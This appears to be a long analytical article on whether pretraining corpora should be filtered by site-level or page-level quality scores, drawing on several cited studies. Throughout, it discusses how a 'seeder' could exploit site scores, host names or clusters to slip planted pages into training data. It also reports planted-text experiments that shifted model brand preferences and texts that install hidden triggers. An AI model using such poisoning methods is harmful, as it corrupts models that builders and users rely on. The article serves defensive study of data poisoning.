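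In a smaller sample of 104,098 documents on 27,950 hosts, the FineWeb classifier's scores had a variance of 0.0131 between hosts and 0.0109 within them, so the intraclass correlation was 0.0131/0.0240, or 0.55. Ostendorff added two multilingual classifiers for this sample, and the twelve correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.65. They barely changed when he raised the minimum to five or ten documents per host.

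### What "about half" means for one page

If a builder guesses that an unfetched page has the web's average FineWeb score, the typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.155. Guessing the host's true average instead reduces it to 0.104. This removes about half the variance but only about a third of the typical error, which is the square root of the variance.

The intraclass correlation is also the correlation between the scores of two pages picked at random from the same host. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and one page of a host was in the top tenth of the web, another page of that host would have about a one in three chance of being there too. The chance for a random page is one in ten. So a good page is evidence that other pages on its host are good, but most of them would still miss a top-tenth cut-off.

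A classifier can have a high intraclass correlation without measuring care or accuracy. In the smaller sample, the four topic classifiers had intraclass correlations of 0.47 to 0.58, so hosts are about as consistent in subject as in "quality". The *DataComp-LM* classifier and Nvidia's quality classifier had intraclass correlations of 0.56 and 0.65, but their scores for the same documents had a rank correlation of −0.46, so many hosts that consistently score high on one must consistently score low on the other.

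### What three pages predict

Ostendorff also tested how well a few pages represent the rest of their host. He took k pages from each host and compared the share scoring above 0.5 with the same share among the host's other pages. He used his own sample, limited to hosts with at least ten pages, and a full crawl that already had GneissWeb labels, limited to hosts with at least thirty. The rank correlation (1 if both shares put the hosts in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated) was 0.53 for three pages and 0.57 for five, and it levelled off by 15 to 20 pages. Very roughly, a correlation of 0.53 means that, of two hosts, the one with the better sample also has the better remaining pages about two times in three.

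The correlation of 0.53 between three pages and the rest of their host is weaker than the headline intraclass correlation of 0.5 suggests. At that value, the model in the previous section predicts a correlation of 0.8 or more. It predicts 0.53 when the intraclass correlation is about 0.2 or slightly less. The likely reason is the threshold. Counting pages above 0.5 ignores the difference between 0.10 and 0.45, and a three-page sample can only produce four different shares. About nine hosts in ten have a median FineWeb score below 0.42, so the typical page on most hosts falls below the threshold. As a site score, the share of pages above a threshold will therefore probably predict less well than the mean page score.

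Even so, three pages were enough to guide a simulated crawler. Ostendorff compared four crawling policies with the same page budget. The simplest fetched the same small number of pages from every host. Another crawled whole hosts in order of harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a host from the rest of the web. The policy he proposes fetched three pages per host, then everything from the hosts whose three pages scored best. The fourth, an oracle, used each host's true share of good pages to set an upper limit.

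At small budgets, sampling three pages first collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as equal depth, and came close to the oracle. At larger budgets, the advantage fell to 1.7 times, since a crawler that fetches most of the web finds most of the good pages anyway. Centrality did little better than equal depth. The gain is large despite the modest correlation, probably because the good pages are concentrated on relatively few hosts, so misordering the poor hosts matters little.

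The simulation favours the policy in one respect, because Ostendorff used the same classifier's scores to choose the hosts and to count the successes. It also only reallocated pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and he trained no model on the result. He showed that a small sample helps find more pages that the classifier scores highly.

### Which pages the record contains

A site's record in a corpus consists of the pages a crawler selected. According to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), Common Crawl takes each crawl's list from the database of earlier crawls, ranks it by harmonic centrality and limits it with a budget for each host. The paper models a crawl as a draw from an urn whose contents keep changing. A uniform urn did not fit the records from 2020 to 2025, so the model divides it into a lasting core of well-linked addresses, which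 every crawl fetches, and a shell of addresses that come and go. The core makes up a larger share of any single crawl than of the urn.

They fitted the model to whole domains, but if something similar happens within a site, a dataset builder mostly sees the site's prominent pages, which may be more alike than its pages overall. Ostendorff acknowledges that Common Crawl's selection may have affected the variation he measured within hosts. A site's score could also change from one crawl to the next because the sample changed, even if the site did not.

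Common Crawl's record is also incomplete for some of the best sites. Across 5.65 million hosts, the correlation between the share of a host's known addresses that Common Crawl had fetched and the share of good pages among them was −0.08. The median share of good pages was 20 per cent on the least-crawled hosts and 4 per cent on the large majority that Common Crawl had fetched almost completely. Ostendorff estimates that this crawl left 58 million good pages unfetched, 62 per cent of them on just 369,534 hosts. Among the hosts he could categorise, news publishers and scholarly archives were the most common.

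### Sampling a site that someone controls

Ostendorff's simulation includes no dishonest hosts. In a live crawl, the first three pages would usually be the front page and pages it links to, all chosen by the site's owner. Someone who wants seeded pages collected could put three good pages in prominent places and the seeded ones further down. A crawler that prioritizes the hosts with the best samples would then fetch the seeded pages too.

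Drawing the three pages at random from all the site's known addresses removes that control, but if one page in a hundred is seeded, the sample will still contain no seeded pages 97 per cent of the time.

| Share of the site's pages that are seeded | Chance that three random pages include none | Random pages needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 299 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
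| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 50% | 13% | 5 |

These figures assume that a seeded page is recognisable once fetched. A clumsy page might be, because of its low score, but a fluent one looks like its neighbours and goes undetected at any sample size. Small samples can also make honest hosts look worse than they are. If half of a host's pages are good, three random pages will all be bad one time in eight.

The harm depends on how the builder uses the sample. If the builder uses it only to decide how much of the site to fetch, every page still has to pass on its own score, and a seeder with three good pages gains only a more thorough crawl. If the builder uses the sample's average to admit the remaining pages unscored, to save computing time, even the most crudely made seeded page gets in.

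### The long tail

Most sites have very few pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted pages per domain in a cleaned, 200-billion-token slice of Common Crawl. Only 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 pages, and 14.7 million had fewer. The counts roughly follow Zipf's law, so the hundredth-largest domain has about a hundredth as many pages as the largest.

If the law held exactly, and the 18,500th-largest domain had 1,000 pages, 58 per cent of domains would have only one or two pages, and together they would hold about 5 per cent of all pages. The 18,500 largest domains would hold about 60 per cent. The real curve will differ, but a site score is probably still mostly noise for most sites, which together hold only a small minority of pages.

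A builder could therefore refuse to pool any site with fewer than 20 pages. Under the same exact law, pooling would then cover 6 per cent of domains but about 84 per cent of pages. The remaining pages would be judged by their own scores. The rule also stops a seeder from benefiting from a new site with three good pages, although putting 20 pages on each site still takes little effort.

Wettig and colleagues merged all the hosts under one domain, so a blogging platform with a million customers counts once. The tail of small sites is longer if the builder pools by host. If the archive files mix pages at random, a host needs about 1,200 pages in the crawl to have three, on average, in a 0.25 per cent sample. Ostendorff's half-and-half split therefore mostly describes large hosts and may not hold for small ones.

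How thinly a corpus's pages are spread across sites depends on how it was built. The largest source in C4, an early corpus filtered from Common Crawl, was the *New York Times* website, with under 0.05 per cent of the pages (*What's In My Big Data?*, 2023). In OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, 1 per cent of the domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022). Site scores would be reliable for most of OpenWebText, but a mistake about one large site would matter much more than in C4.

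### Language inside the site score

The *DataComp-LM* classifier scores non-English hosts much higher than English ones, so pages on the same host get similar scores partly because they are usually in the same language. If hosts divide evenly into two groups with average scores a and b, the difference between the groups adds ((a − b)/2)² to the variance between hosts. Ostendorff's smaller sample divides almost evenly, into 13,670 English and 14,186 other hosts. The last column of the table subtracts this added variance. It is a rough estimate because the averages are for hosts and the variances are for pages.

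| Classifier | Average, English hosts | Average, other hosts | Intraclass correlation | Without the language gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC quality | 0.541 | 0.352 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| *DataComp-LM* | 0.041 | 0.367 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| FineWeb (fast copy) | 0.220 | 0.223 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

For the FineWeb classifier, language makes no difference, and the estimate of "about half" holds. For the other two, nearly half of the variance between hosts may be due to the difference between English and other languages. One of these two classifiers scores English higher, and the other scores it lower.

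This matters most for sites that publish in more than one language. Suppose half of a site's pages are in English and score 0.001 on the *DataComp-LM* classifier, and the other half are in another language and score 0.29. The site's mean is about 0.145. With a smoothing weight of 0.5, each English page gets a blended score of 0.073, which is above the median of nine English hosts in ten. The pages that raised the score are ones an English-only corpus would discard. A seeder could deliberately raise the scores of English pages this way by adding machine translations to a site. With Nvidia's classifier, the same translations would lower the English pages' scores.

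A builder can avoid both effects by removing other languages before scoring, as the Olmo 3 team did. In a multilingual corpus, the builder can instead give each site a separate score for each language. Neither method helps with a page that mixes languages.

### When a bias belongs to a community

The same happens with any trait that a site's pages share and that a classifier scores high or low. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to infer who had made each site and where, and ran ten filters on one other random page from each. One filter was a copy of the classifier for GPT-3, which favoured text like Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Dropping the tenth of pages that this classifier scored lowest removed a third of the pages from sites whose makers called themselves home inspectors. Keeping only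 the top tenth retained 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages.

Removal rates also varied by location. CLD2, a program that detects a page's language, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page if its site was associated with Eastern Asia as with Northern Europe. This was partly because language detectors misjudged English text full of foreign names and partly because some pages contained two languages. Lucy and colleagues tested only one page per site, so they did not measure how evenly the bias affects a site's pages. But a site's occupation and location are the same on every page, so averaging more pages will not remove their effect.

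Gururangan and colleagues came closer to testing a site score. They ran their own copy of the GPT-3 classifier on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers, then averaged the scores for each paper. Averages were higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. The individual effects were small, with a doubling of local house prices going with one extra percentage point, but they add up. The published coefficients imply that a paper in a wholly urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees would score about 11 points above one in a wholly rural county where 20 per cent do and houses cost a quarter as much. All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

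Pooling can increase the effect of such a gap. Suppose two communities write equally well, but a classifier scores one of them 0.10 lower on every page. Their sites average 0.65 and 0.55, the cut-off is 0.60, and scores vary as much as in the earlier examples, with half the variance between sites and half within them. Filtering by page score keeps 58 per cent of the favoured community's pages and 42 per cent of the other's. Filtering whole sites by their average score keeps 61 and 39 per cent.

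Pooling widens the gap by about six points, but its larger effect is on how the loss is spread across sites. With page scores alone, a typical site in the disfavoured community still gets 39 per cent of its pages into the corpus, while the whole-site rule excludes the site entirely. A model would then be trained on nothing from that school, town or trade association, not even its best work.

Later classifiers use other reference texts and have other preferences. Wettig and colleagues found that selecting pages with the FineWeb classifier multiplied the share of science and technology by 3.8 and cut the share of entertainment to a fifth. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that African American Language made up as little as 0.007 per cent of documents in 12 pretraining corpora, and that most of the automated filters tested were more likely to keep texts in White Mainstream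 English. Those filters would penalise every page of a community site written in African American Language.

One remedy is to score sites only against others of the same language, region or subject. Ostendorff suggests reserving part of the crawl for sites that score poorly, but notes that nobody has tested this. Both approaches would also let in more seeded text, because a seeder can imitate a poorly scored community as easily as a well-scored one.

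The bias is harder to defend because the same scores did not separate reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. Gururangan and colleagues compared the quality scores of about 9,900 articles from outlets that a fact-checking site rated as reliable with those of 7,700 from outlets it rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two distributions. Pooling the articles by outlet would not have helped, because both groups score about the same on average.

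## Pretraining runs that select by site or by page

A site's past page scores partly predict how a classifier will score its next page, but model builders care about the quality of the trained model. The direct test is to compare a model trained on text chosen by site with one trained on text chosen by page. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) ran the fullest such test in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*. Rather than use a quality classifier, they measured how well 90 existing models predict each site's text and favoured the sites that good models predict better than poor models do.

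### Scoring a site by other models' losses

The 90 models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The 9,841 sites are those with at least 25 pages in a sample of RedPajama V2, a web corpus in five languages. The paper calls these sites domains, but its lists include names such as 2gringos.blogspot.com, so they are hosts in the sense used here.

For every model and every site, the team computed the model's loss on 25 pages, however many more the site had. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a low loss means that the model found the text predictable. Each model also has an error rate on a benchmark. A site's coefficient measures how well the order of the models by loss on that site agrees with their order by benchmark error:

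coefficient = sum, over all pairs of models k and l, of sign(error_k − error_l) × (rank_k − rank_l)

Here rank_k is model k's place when the models are sorted by loss on the site, lowest first. The sign is +1 if k makes more errors than l and −1 if it makes fewer. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each direction. This invented example with three models counts each pair once, which halves every coefficient but leaves the order of the sites unchanged.

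| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark error | 20% | 30% | 50% | |
| Loss on an encyclopaedia | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 4 |
| Loss on a forum | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2 |
| Loss on a coupon site | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −4 |

On the forum, B makes more errors than A and its loss ranks two places higher, which adds 2. C also makes more errors than A and its loss ranks one place higher, which adds 1. C makes more errors than B, but its loss ranks one place lower, which subtracts 1, so the total is 2. The coupon site scores −4 because the worst model predicts it best.

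The team then takes all the text of each site once, in descending order of coefficient, until the token budget is full. If the encyclopaedia has 60 million tokens, the forum has 30 million and the budget is 80 million, the training set is the whole encyclopaedia and two thirds of the forum. The coefficient depends only on ranks, so one extreme loss has little effect on it. If C's loss on the encyclopaedia were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the coefficient would still be 4.

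### Why a correlation might find good text

The theory assumes that a model's benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of its losses on the sites, where each site has an unknown weight. If no weight is negative, a builder can mix the sites in proportion to their weights. The training loss on that mixture is the same weighted sum, so lowering it also lowers the predicted benchmark error.

That leaves the weights to estimate. Thrush and colleagues prove that, if the losses follow independent bell curves, the expected coefficient of a site with weight w is

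(2/π) × arcsin(w / (2√(1 + σ²)))

where σ is the spread of the noise. This rises with w, so on average the coefficients put the sites in the same order as the true weights would.

Real losses are far from independent, because a strong model predicts almost everything better than a weak one. In the paper, the weighted losses explained 89 per cent of the variation in held-out models' results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, while a plain average of each model's loss over all sites explained 86 per cent. The weighted losses did better on seven of eight tests, so the weights help, but a site's losses mostly reflect the model's general strength, and selection has to rely on the small remainder.

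The top-ranked sites are an odd mix. The ten highest for an average of 22 benchmarks include the British and Australian weather services, a mathematics site for schools and the European Union's disease agency, but also a currency-rate site and what looks like a service for finding out who owns a web address. The top sites for ARC Easy include opticians and children's hospitals. When nearly ten thousand sites are ranked on 25 pages each, some will reach the top by luck, which may explain a few of these. The coefficient also estimates only how useful a site is for a particular test, not how trustworthy it is.

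### What the runs found

The first runs trained small models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens each. The team ranked seven ways of choosing the training text on each of eight tests, then averaged the ranks. Four tests were in English. The other four were German, Spanish, French and Italian translations of one of these, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

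| How the team chose the training text | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text that shares short runs of words with the test (a method called DSIR) | 4.500 |
| Random pages in the language of the test | 4.000 |
| Random pages | 3.750 |
| *DataComp-LM* classifier, English pages only | 3.750 |
| *DataComp-LM* classifier, all languages | 3.250 |
| Perplexity correlations | 1.750 |
| *DataComp-LM* classifier, pages in the language of the test only | 1.375 |

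Perplexity correlations ranked well ahead of random selection and slightly behind the best use of the *DataComp-LM* classifier. That classifier's average rank improved from 3.75 to 1.375 when the team changed only the language filter applied before it. Half the tests are not in English, so any method that selects text in the right language gets a better average rank.

The correlation method picks up a site's language without instructions. When the team aimed it at the French test, the French share of the selected text rose from 10 to 17 per cent. The language of the site was the strongest pattern in the table of losses. Some of what looks like a site's quality is its language, as with the site scores of quality classifiers.

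Many data selection methods work in small experiments and fail in larger ones, so Thrush and colleagues published a plan for bigger runs before starting them, which committed them to reporting bad results. The largest models had 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens, and the main measure was the average score on the 22 benchmarks. On the raw *DataComp-LM* pool, the method beat the *DataComp-LM* classifier, and its advantage grew with model size. On a pool that had already been heavily filtered, it gave no gain.

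Both results were predictable from the coefficients. They ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw pool, while in the filtered pool the lowest was 0.23 and nearly all were above 0.29. If these figures are on the scale of the formula above, the highest possible value is one third, because arcsin(1/2) is π/6. Almost every site that survived the filters would then be close to the maximum, with little difference between them. Judging by benchmarks, selecting by site and ordinary page filtering seem to remove much of the same text.

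### Whole sites against single pages

The method has two forms. The first selects whole sites, as in the encyclopaedia example. In the second, the team also trains a fastText classifier to tell the text of the chosen sites from the text of the others, then uses it to score each page separately. The average rank of 1.75 and the larger runs come from the second form.

When the team trained small models on whole sites, without the extra classifier, the results were slightly worse. The team suggests that the classifier may help because it works on pages instead of sites, so it can drop the poor pages of a chosen site and keep the good pages of a rejected one. Another possible reason is that each site's coefficient is based on 25 pages, which puts some sites in the wrong group by chance, and a classifier trained on thousands of sites averages out many of these errors. The experiment doesn't separate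 the two explanations.

The advantage is smaller than one might expect, given that about half of the variation in page scores is within sites. The classifier's training labels are probably part of the reason. They are assigned to whole sites, so every thin or broken page on a chosen site counts as an example of good text.

The first form is equivalent to a blended score with a smoothing weight of 1. In the second form, the site's record affects pages only through what the classifier learns. Neither form uses an intermediate weight, so these runs don't help in choosing L.

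The two forms differ far more in how they handle seeded text than in their benchmark results. If 1 per cent of a site's pages are seeded, a random sample of 25 pages will miss them all 78 per cent of the time. Even if one turns up, it is only one page in 25 and affects the coefficient only if it changes the order of the models. The whole site then goes into the training set, including pages that would have failed any filter. The page classifier would catch some of the clumsy pages, but it would also let in fluent seeded pages from sites that the first form rejects.

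Later work has moved further towards single documents. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) scores each document directly and uses both forms of the earlier approach as separate baselines. It argues that grouping documents by site is a human rule of thumb that selection doesn't need.

### Sites as teachers

The Chinese company DeepSeek used site records in a working pipeline to select pages by subject rather than general quality. For *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted to collect as much mathematical text from Common Crawl as they could. They started with OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical pages, and trained a fastText classifier to tell 500,000 of its pages from 500,000 ordinary ones. They ran the classifier over 40 billion web pages and kept the top-scoring 40 billion tokens.

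The classifier missed many mathematical pages because the first collection, on which it was trained, was not varied enough. The team therefore grouped Common Crawl by site and calculated the share of each site's pages that the classifier had collected. They counted a site as mathematical if the share was over 10 per cent, as it was for the question-and-answer site MathOverflow. People then marked which addresses on these sites held mathematics, such as everything under mathoverflow.net/questions. The team added the pages at those addresses that the classifier had missed to the training examples for the next classifier.

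After four rounds the team had 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens. They stopped because the third round had already found nearly 98 per cent of what the fourth did. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this corpus solved 23.8 per cent of a set of school word problems. The same model solved 14.3 per cent when trained on the best existing corpus, and 2.9 per cent without mathematical training. These runs compare whole corpora that also differ in size and language, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the site step.

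The 10 per cent rule scores a site by its share of pages above a threshold, with a much lower bar than a builder would set for reputation. As described, it has no minimum number of pages, so a single collected page qualifies any site with nine pages or fewer. This does limited damage because qualifying doesn't put a site's pages in the corpus. A person looks at the site's structure, and its pages then serve as examples for a classifier that still has to accept each page.

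A seeder who posts on an approved forum could get a page into those examples without any check on that page. But it would be one example among hundreds of thousands and would hardly change the value of any word. The same is true of the page classifier that Thrush and colleagues train. In both designs, a mistake about a site changes the classifier only slightly, whereas a whole-site rule would admit the site's pages directly.

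### Pooling over similar text

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) groups pages by content instead of by site. It turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning, then merges the nearest documents into clusters and those clusters into larger ones, over six levels. Starting at the top level, it takes a random sample of up to 100 pieces of text from a cluster and has a large language model rate each from 0 to 5. If the average is high enough, the whole cluster becomes a candidate for training. If the average is low enough, the method discards the whole cluster. Otherwise, it repeats the process on the smaller clusters inside.

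The method saves compute because the language model that takes the most compute to run rates fewer than 10 per cent of the texts. The team trained models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Filtering this way improved benchmark results by a relative 1 to 5 per cent over no filtering. It also beat the FineWeb classifier, which filters page by page, at the two smaller model sizes and matched it at the largest. The team calls that comparison inconclusive because the two filters relied on ratings from different language models.

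The paper gives a guarantee about the average quality of the kept text. With N samples per cluster and K clusters at the end, that average is below the threshold by at most √(ln(1.3K/δ)/N), except with probability δ. For 100 samples, 1,000 clusters and a δ of 0.05, the margin is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments used a tighter statistical method, so the margin in practice was probably much smaller. The guarantee applies to the average of everything kept, and a few seeded pages barely change the average of a good cluster, just as they barely change the average of a good site.

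Clustering changes which pages a seeded page is grouped with. On a site, an isolated seeder benefits from the record of honest pages that other people wrote on any subject. In a cluster, the seeded page is grouped with similar texts from across the web. A campaign that posts many versions of one claim might even fill most of a small cluster, and the rater would then judge the campaign's text directly. This would help only if the rater could see something wrong with the text. A seeder could also supply most of a cluster by picking a subject on which there is little other text.

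In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rate text on four qualities, including educational value. They compared ratings across "domains", meaning named parts of a corpus, such as Wikipedia, books or the code-sharing site GitHub. They sorted the general web pages, which have no such label, into 25 clusters by vocabulary. Ratings varied widely within every named source and almost every cluster. All the named sources contributed to the top 5 per cent for educational value, so the team concluded that selecting whole sources would be a poor way to choose text.

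They selected single documents and kept each source's share of the corpus fixed, so a source's average score did not affect which documents were chosen. Selecting 30 billion tokens out of 260 billion by educational value gave an average of 46.7 per cent over ten tasks, compared with 44.9 per cent for random selection. Random selection reached 46.8 per cent with 50 per cent more data. Favouring text that resembled Wikipedia gave 42.9 per cent, worse than random selection.

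The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Busa-Fekete's team found that ratings within a cluster are more alike than ratings from the whole corpus at every level of clustering, and that they become more alike as the clusters get smaller. Twenty-five clusters are too coarse a division of much of the web. Small hosts also divide the web finely, though by publisher, and Ostendorff's correlations of around 0.5 indicate that pages within a small host are still far from uniform.

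### Letting the model weigh the source

All these methods judge a site's quality before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead let the model learn about it during training. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put the host's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model learns to predict the document given the name, but is not trained to predict the name itself. They leave the names out for the last 10 per cent so that the finished model also works without them. A model that saw names throughout scored 28.8 per cent on a set of hard science questions that came without them, against 42.7 per cent for a model trained without names.

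The reasoning is that people read a joke about a chief executive differently from a biography because they know where each appeared, while an ordinary language model receives both as plain text. In the main experiment, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent over ten tasks with host names and 55.7 without. Without host names, it needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Gains appeared at every size from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though limited resources allowed only one run of each experiment.

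Applying the *DataComp-LM* classifier again to a pool it had already filtered gave 56.0. Thrush's team saw the same diminishing return on its filtered pool, and using host names overcame it without extra computation.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the names with meaningless codes, and this worked about as well. The model therefore seems to benefit mainly from knowing which documents belong together. The team suspects that it learns to give more attention to the useful sources, which would amount to scoring sites implicitly. This implicit score should depend on the amount of evidence, as the Spearman-Brown weight does, since a model can learn little about a host from two pages.

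Real names carry extra information, however. A model trained with names scored 60.9 per cent on common-sense questions when the address of the trivia site factmonster.com came before them, and 53.6 per cent when the message board 4chan's address did. Made-up names such as factquizmaster.com also improved results slightly, presumably because the model responded to the words in them, even though it had never seen those hosts.

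This would give a seeder a new way to influence the model, which the study did not set out to examine. If someone registers a domain that sounds like a reference work, the model might learn its pages alongside those of real reference works. Using meaningless codes instead of domain names would remove that advantage with little loss in performance. The codes would not help when a trusted host later starts to publish seeded pages, because its old and new pages carry the same code. Adding the year to the code might help, but it would split each host's evidence into smaller pieces.

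It is also unclear whether, once the names disappear, the model keeps a seeded claim tied to the host where it appeared or treats it as general knowledge. The last tenth of training is meant to make what the model learned available without the names, which suggests it would become general knowledge.

### What benchmark gains leave open

The methods expose a corpus to seeding in different ways. The table shows what happens under each method to one clumsy seeded page in a group of pages with a good record.

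| Method | Pages that share a record | What happens to the clumsy page |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity correlations, whole sites | Those on one host | Enters with its host |
| Perplexity correlations, then a page classifier | Those on one host, as training labels only | Has to pass on its own words |
| DeepSeek's 10 per cent rule | Those on one host, as training examples only | May become an example, but has to pass on its own words |
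| Clusters of similar text | Those with similar content | Enters with its cluster, if the cluster it falls into is a good one |
| Host names in front of documents | Those on one host | Enters if earlier filters allow it, and the model learns it under the host's name |

The runs in the first two rows had nearly the same benchmark results, although one admits every page of a chosen site and the other checks each page. Those results alone give a builder little reason to prefer either method.

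These benchmarks would almost inevitably miss a small number of planted pages. Roughly 250 documents can install a hidden trigger. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up less than 0.01 per cent of even the smallest training set here, the 3.2 billion tokens of Thrush's first runs. Selection methods gain their one or two points by changing most of the training text, so swapping 250 documents in or out would not noticeably change the scores. The benchmarks also cover school science, everyday physics and the last words of passages, while someone planting pages may care about one product or one phrase. A hidden trigger is the extreme case, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears, and no benchmark question contains it.

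Benchmarks can even mislead. If a site's record keeps decent pages that would otherwise be dropped, results might well improve, and a builder would count that in the rule's favour even though the same rule also keeps clumsy seeded pages.

None of these runs tested which selection method would let planted pages through. A builder could add a few thousand marked pages to a corpus, some fluent and some clumsy, some alone on good sites and some on sites with a long clean record, then apply each method and count how many marked pages remain. This would take much less compute than the experiments the teams did run, because it doesn't require training a language model. Training would be necessary only to find out how many of the remaining pages it takes to change what a model does.

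## Experiments with planted text

Pooling can only spread information that page scores already contain, so it matters whether planted text scores differently from honest text. Several teams have run planted text through the kinds of filter that corpus builders use. The filters caught garbled text well but did little to separate fluent falsehoods from honest writing.

### Planted comments in a simulated pipeline

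Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page reaches a training corpus. They took 200 archive files from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, found the comment sections on the 181,857 pages inside, and replaced the existing comments with their own, without posting anything on real sites. Then they ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for Olmo 3 and counted the planted comments that remained.

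The estimate multiplies three rates:

chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments that survive extraction × share of those that survive filtering

The team found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. At 0.13 per cent, a seeder who wanted 250 planted comments in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages.

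The 5.5 per cent is the product of three pass rates. Hand-written rules passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of the pages that got through both. The rules and the English filter together passed about 12 per cent, close to the 15 per cent of all Common Crawl documents that survived the equivalent steps for Olmo 3. Most of the pages with planted comments therefore probably failed for reasons unrelated to the comments.

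The true chance of inclusion may be lower, because the 3.4 per cent includes every page with a comment section. In a separate count, only 23 per cent of such pages let visitors post without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the estimated chance of inclusion to about 0.03 per cent, and spam protection that leaves no sign in a page's code would lower it further. The team also examined advertisements, but a seeder could not use them to plant text. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, the team found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

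### A comment shares its page's score

Pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for the same kind of page with its original comments. Graf and colleagues do not treat the difference as significant. Even if it is real, the filters removed planted comments only slightly more often than ordinary ones.

This happens because the filters score whole documents. Suppose the words of a 1,000-word article have an average value of 1.5, which gives a fastText score of 0.82. Someone then adds a 38-word comment whose words average −2. The comment alone would score 0.12 and fail any sensible cut-off, but the average over all 1,038 words is still 1.37, so the page scores 0.80. The article supplies 96 per cent of the words, so the page score is in effect a blended score for the comment, with a smoothing weight of 0.96 on the article.

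Pooling over the site averages the scores again. The comment lowered its page's score by 0.02, which lowers the mean of a 100-page site by 0.0002. No rule based on that mean could respond to a change that small. Pooling would still change which comments enter the training data, because it would raise the scores of some pages that carry them and lower the scores of others. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

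Scoring a comment separately requires extracting it from the article first. Graf and colleagues suggest using extraction software that removes comments or filters them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. They tested neither idea. The lower weight would depend on the source, as a site score does, but it would reflect how open the page is rather than how well its text reads. Removing all comments would also remove useful ones, such as readers' corrections.

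### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether such text affects models trained on it by training models of five sizes on web text with small amounts of planted text mixed in. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the company names and measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the planted preference. Models trained without planted text did so 52 to 55 per cent of the time.

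The team then instruction-tuned each model, training it further on example conversations to turn it into an assistant. These conversations contained no planted text. The table shows the gains, in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Gain after pretraining | Gain after instruction tuning | Share of the gain left |
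|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

After pretraining, the planted text had shifted models of every size by about the same amount, but instruction tuning removed more of the shift from the larger models. For the largest model, the gain after tuning was between 2.3 and 3.3 points whether planted text made up 0.001 or 0.1 per cent of the training data. With only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, gains that small may be noise. Planted text without any question-and-answer labels shifted the models about as much before tuning, but after tuning no measurable shift remained at the two largest sizes.

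The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives a rough count of the planted tokens in its training data. The smallest model gained 9.5 points from about 260,000 planted tokens, at a rate of 0.01 per cent. The 709-million-parameter model gained 11.1 points from about 284,000, at a tenth of that rate.

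These amounts are far above 250 comments. The smallest amount of planted text given to the largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length used in the simulation. At an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, a seeder would have to try about eight million pages to place that many. The team trained no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether the effect keeps fading in models of the size companies deploy.

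### Garbled text

Planted text that looks odd is much easier to catch. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the owner of a dataset to find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The planted texts teach a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the texts. An optimisation procedure picks the tokens, and the texts read as jumbles of unrelated words and word fragments. Less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens was enough to teach the response, and the models' benchmark results barely changed.

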